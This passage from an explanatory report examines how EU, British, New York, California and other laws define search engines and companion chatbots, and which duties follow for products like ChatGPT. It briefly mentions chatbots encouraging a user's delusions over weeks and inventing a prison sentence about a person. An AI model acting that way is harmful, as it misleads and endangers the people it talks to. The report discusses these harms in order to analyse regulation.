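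ChatGPT is harder to divide in this way. Snapchat users know whether they are posting publicly or messaging a friend, but ChatGPT users type everything into the same box, and the model often decides whether to search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it runs a search for 46% of queries. Before the designation, they argued that everyone who uses ChatGPT should therefore count towards the threshold.

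They also argue that a model answering from its training does much the same job as a search engine, because it stores knowledge and retrieves it on request. This stretches the definition a long way, because such a model isn't searching any websites. By the same argument, a large model running on a laptop without an internet connection would be a search engine. Recital 119 does not support this argument, because the chatbot it describes does search the web.

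But the duties may still cover chat, because OpenAI must assess risks from its search engine and from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as one. If chat is excluded, OpenAI would have to consider what happens when ChatGPT finds a dangerous medical page, but perhaps not what happens when it encourages someone's delusions for weeks without searching. The lawsuits over GPT-4o mostly concern the second kind of harm.

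### A search engine's duties without an intermediary's immunity

The DSA also limits the liability of intermediaries. A company that hosts users' material, for example, is generally not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. This protection covers information that a user supplied, while the duties of a very large search engine depend on what the service does and how many people use it. A company can therefore owe those duties for the whole service and still have no protection for a sentence its model wrote.

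Google is already in this position. The Commission designated Google Search in 2023, and the Munich court still held Google directly responsible for a false AI Overview.

ChatGPT's position is complicated because Article 3(j) covers only an "intermediary service", and the DSA recognises three kinds: services that transmit information, those that store it temporarily to speed up transmission, and those that host it. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines should be classed as hosts, but scholars disagree. During the negotiations, the EU's member states wanted to list search engines separately and give them the same protection as temporary storage services, but the final law does neither.

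Lorente and Gardhouse consider ChatGPT a host only for what users give it, such as their prompts and the files they upload to custom GPTs. They do not count its answers as hosted content because they accept an objection by Hacker and colleagues that the model, not the user, produces the text.

Suppose a user uploads the false report about Harlow Roofing, the fictional firm from earlier sections, to a public custom GPT. OpenAI could claim a host's protection for the uploaded report until somebody complains. If ChatGPT then invents a prison sentence for the firm's owner, OpenAI would not have that protection, because no user supplied the claim. The company might point out in court that the Commission treats ChatGPT as an intermediary, but that classification does not establish who wrote the claim.

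Intermediaries have immunity because a company cannot check everything that strangers write. Very large services have extra duties because a mistake in one can affect millions of people. These different purposes explain why OpenAI can have an intermediary's duties without its immunity, though it could complain about that.

### Ofcom and the British definition

The British definition covers more services. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a search engine only has to search more than one website or database. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, confirmed in an open letter of November 2024 that the definition includes generative AI tools that do this. An assistant that looks things up on several news sites is therefore a search service in Britain, even if it could not search "in principle, all websites". A shop's chatbot is not a search service if it consults only the shop's own help pages.

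Ofcom also explained that a service counts as "user-to-user", the Act's category for social networks and similar sites, if it lets people share with other users the chatbots they have made. This includes many role-play apps. The Act left a gap for a companion that talks privately to one person, does not search the web and offers no way to share content, although separate rules apply if it produces pornography. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would close this gap by applying the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Whether a chatbot counts as a search service would then matter much less for those duties.

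### Two definitions of a companion

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. As set out in New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". It does this by:

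1. remembering earlier conversations and the user's preferences to personalise the interaction and keep it going;
2. asking emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user; and
3. keeping up a conversation about personal matters.

The word "and" suggests that a system must do all three. The law excludes customer service bots, systems that businesses use internally, and any system "primarily designed and marketed for" improving efficiency or helping with research or technical problems. The company's marketing is therefore part of the legal test.

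The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, depends more on what a chatbot can do. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user’s social needs". Signs of this include human-like features and an ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions. A chatbot can meet the definition even if the company did not intend it to.

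Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls this definition slightly broader than New York's because it does not mention stored user history or unsolicited prompts. The difference could be more than slight for a general assistant, which may be capable of keeping someone company even though nobody built it for that purpose. *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, by the lawyers VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter, also notes this breadth.

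SB 243 has exclusions too, but they are narrower. It exempts a bot that is "used only for" customer service, productivity, technical assistance and similar work. A video game character is exempt only if it talks only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health. A voice-controlled speaker is exempt only if it does not sustain a relationship and is unlikely to provoke an emotional response. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill* explains that a chatbot's purpose affects whether the law applies only if one of these exemptions covers it.

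### What the companion laws require

New York passed a second, much stricter law in 2026 to protect minors. The table compares its main rules with those of the two earlier laws. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) is the source for New York's 2025 law, and the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) is the source for the new one.

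| | New York, 2025 | California, SB 243 | New York, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is not human | All users, at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and every three hours | Anyone who might reasonably be misled, and all known minors | No output may suggest to a minor that it is human or alive |
| Self-harm | Detect signs of it and refer the user to crisis services | Keep and publish a protocol that includes crisis referrals | No output may promote or facilitate it |
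| Other rules for minors | None | Break reminders every three hours; measures against sexual content | A ban on twelve "unsafe" features |
| Who can sue | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general, for up to $25,000 per violation |

From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The figures will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that a chatbot attracts many people in distress or that its developer is good at detecting them.

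Some campaigners thought California had done too little. James Steyer of the children's group Common Sense Media called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day he signed SB 243. The vetoed bill would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. Newsom's reason was that such broad prohibitions might amount to banning children from using conversational bots at all (DLA Piper, 2025).

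Newsom signed another chatbot law on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing the company. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Developers must also assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

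The parental alert might save a child whose family doesn't know the child is in danger, but it might also lead some teenagers to hide their feelings from the chatbot, especially those who fear their parents.

### New York's wider law for minors

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The law calls such a system a "covered AI companion", but the definition does not require companionship, so a homework helper or coding assistant could easily qualify.

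The legislature also removed the exclusion based on marketing. A tool for research, efficiency or technical assistance can still be exempt, but only if the company offers it solely for that purpose and it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". A coding assistant that also answers questions about break-ups would not be exempt, even if its website mentioned only coding.

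The twelve banned features include sexual content and encouraging secrecy or self-harm, which few people would defend. They also include flattery, personal opinions and any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal or professional relationship with the user. A chatbot may not use what a minor told it about their health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier, or in any previous session. This would stop a homework helper from remembering that a pupil has dyslexia, as well as stopping a companion from bringing up last week's break-up.

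In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, said it was unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, a chatbot that tells a pupil "you have a real talent for algebra" might be encouraging or flattering them. The attorney general can issue more detailed rules, and the governor and legislature can still amend the wording, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*.

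The law will also affect adults. A company may offer the banned features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor, and the user's claim to be an adult is not enough. Anyone who refuses an age check should therefore get the version for minors.

### Other states, Congress and China

LaCasse reports that twelve American states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) describes how technology companies have sought definitions that would exempt some of their most important products from the duties such laws impose.

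Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. The House approved a children's online safety package in June 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that differences with the Senate's versions made its future unclear. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own on chatbots and addictive design. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators have called the House package "toothless".

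Two other bills concern chatbots specifically. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June in response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). A bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would ban romantic interactions between chatbots and children and require parental safeguards (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)).

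In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into the risks to children who use chatbots as companions. It demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet and Character.AI's developer, so it was evidently interested in how children use chatbots and not only in products sold as companions. Such an inquiry is a way to gather information and does not mean that a company has broken the law.

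China's internet regulator also proposed a definition based mainly on function. Its draft rules of December 2025 covered services that imitate human personality and communication and interact with people emotionally. The draft required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and required a human to take over if a user explicitly raised suicide. The second requirement goes further than the American laws and would be expensive for a service with millions of users.

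### Four products under each definition

The same product can fall into different categories depending on the law. The table's answers for the American laws assume that the user is in the state concerned, and the last column covers cases where the company has not established that the user is an adult. Several answers are uncertain because they depend on how courts read words such as "capable" and "designed".

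| Product | EU search engine | New York, 2025 | California, SB 243 | New York, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer page | Yes, as part of a search engine | No | Probably not | Probably, if users can continue the conversation |
| General assistant with memory and web search | Yes, at least for search | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| The same assistant, used nightly for comfort | Yes, at least for search | Uncertain | Probably, and easier to prove | Yes |
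| Role-play app without web search | No | Probably, if it does all three things on New York's list | Yes | Yes |

An AI answer page has little in common with a companion as long as it gives one answer per query. It becomes more like one if the user can reply, as in Google's AI Mode. If Google argued that AI Mode is a research tool and therefore exempt from New York's 2026 law, a court would probably reject the argument. The exemption requires a tool that cannot go beyond its purpose, and people can ask a search engine about anything. If "research" included every subject, that limit would have no effect.

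The general assistant is hardest to classify under the two laws of 2025. It remembers the user and can discuss personal matters, but New York's definition covers it only if it also asks emotional questions without prompting and its company designed it to simulate a relationship. California's definition does not include these conditions, and an assistant that can hold a friendly conversation and continue it the next day is probably capable of meeting someone's social needs.

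If a user starts talking to an assistant every night for comfort, the assistant's status under New York's 2025 law may not change, because the software has not changed. The conversations could still be evidence of how the assistant was designed, for instance if it regularly opens with "did you manage to sleep after yesterday?" Even then, the company could rely on the exclusion for products it designed and marketed mainly for efficiency or research. In California, the nightly conversations would be good evidence that the assistant can meet social needs, and would make it hard to claim that people use it only for productivity.

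The role-play app is the clearest example of a companion chatbot under California law, unless it is a game whose characters can talk only about the game. New York's 2025 definition might exclude an app whose characters forget everything between sessions. The 2026 law would still cover that app and would stop minors from using most of its appealing features, because it prohibits characters from even suggesting to minors that they are fictional humans.

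### Changing the description or changing the product

Changing how a product is described could help a company most under New York's 2025 law, which excludes products "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency. Microsoft once promoted Copilot as a companion and now presents it as a tool for work. The new marketing would help Microsoft if a court had to decide whether the exclusion covers Copilot. But the product's design must also qualify, so new advertisements would not be enough for an app whose characters still tell users they love them.

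The same change would achieve much less in California. SB 243 applies to chatbots based on what they can do, and Microsoft would have to show that people used Copilot only for exempt purposes. Under New York's 2026 law, a company would have to make its assistant refuse unrelated questions, which would ruin a general assistant but might suit a specialised coding tool.

A company's description of its product has the least effect under the DSA. If OpenAI stopped calling ChatGPT's search function "search", the function would still retrieve web pages. To leave the category, OpenAI would have to remove web search or lose most of its European users. The Commission does end designations when services lose users. It did so for Stripchat, an adult website, in May 2025, and the additional duties lapsed four months later.

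Tests based on function are harder to avoid, and they cover people who use an assistant as a companion. They also cover many products that pose little danger. This matters little when the law requires a plan for users in crisis, because any popular chatbot will have some such users. It matters more when the law bans chatbots from giving opinions or using memory, as New York's does for minors, because a broad definition removes useful features from harmless tools. A legislature that wants strict prohibitions has more reason to define the product narrowly, or to aim each prohibition at a specific behaviour that is harmful in any chatbot.

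A company may also want its chatbot to count as a search engine. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law separate from the DSA, requires Google to share search data with rivals. Search Engine Journal reports that a July 2026 decision allows chatbots with search functions to qualify for this data if they meet the Digital Markets Act's definition of a search engine. OpenAI could therefore have a commercial reason to describe ChatGPT as a search engine, even though that description brings it more duties under the DSA.
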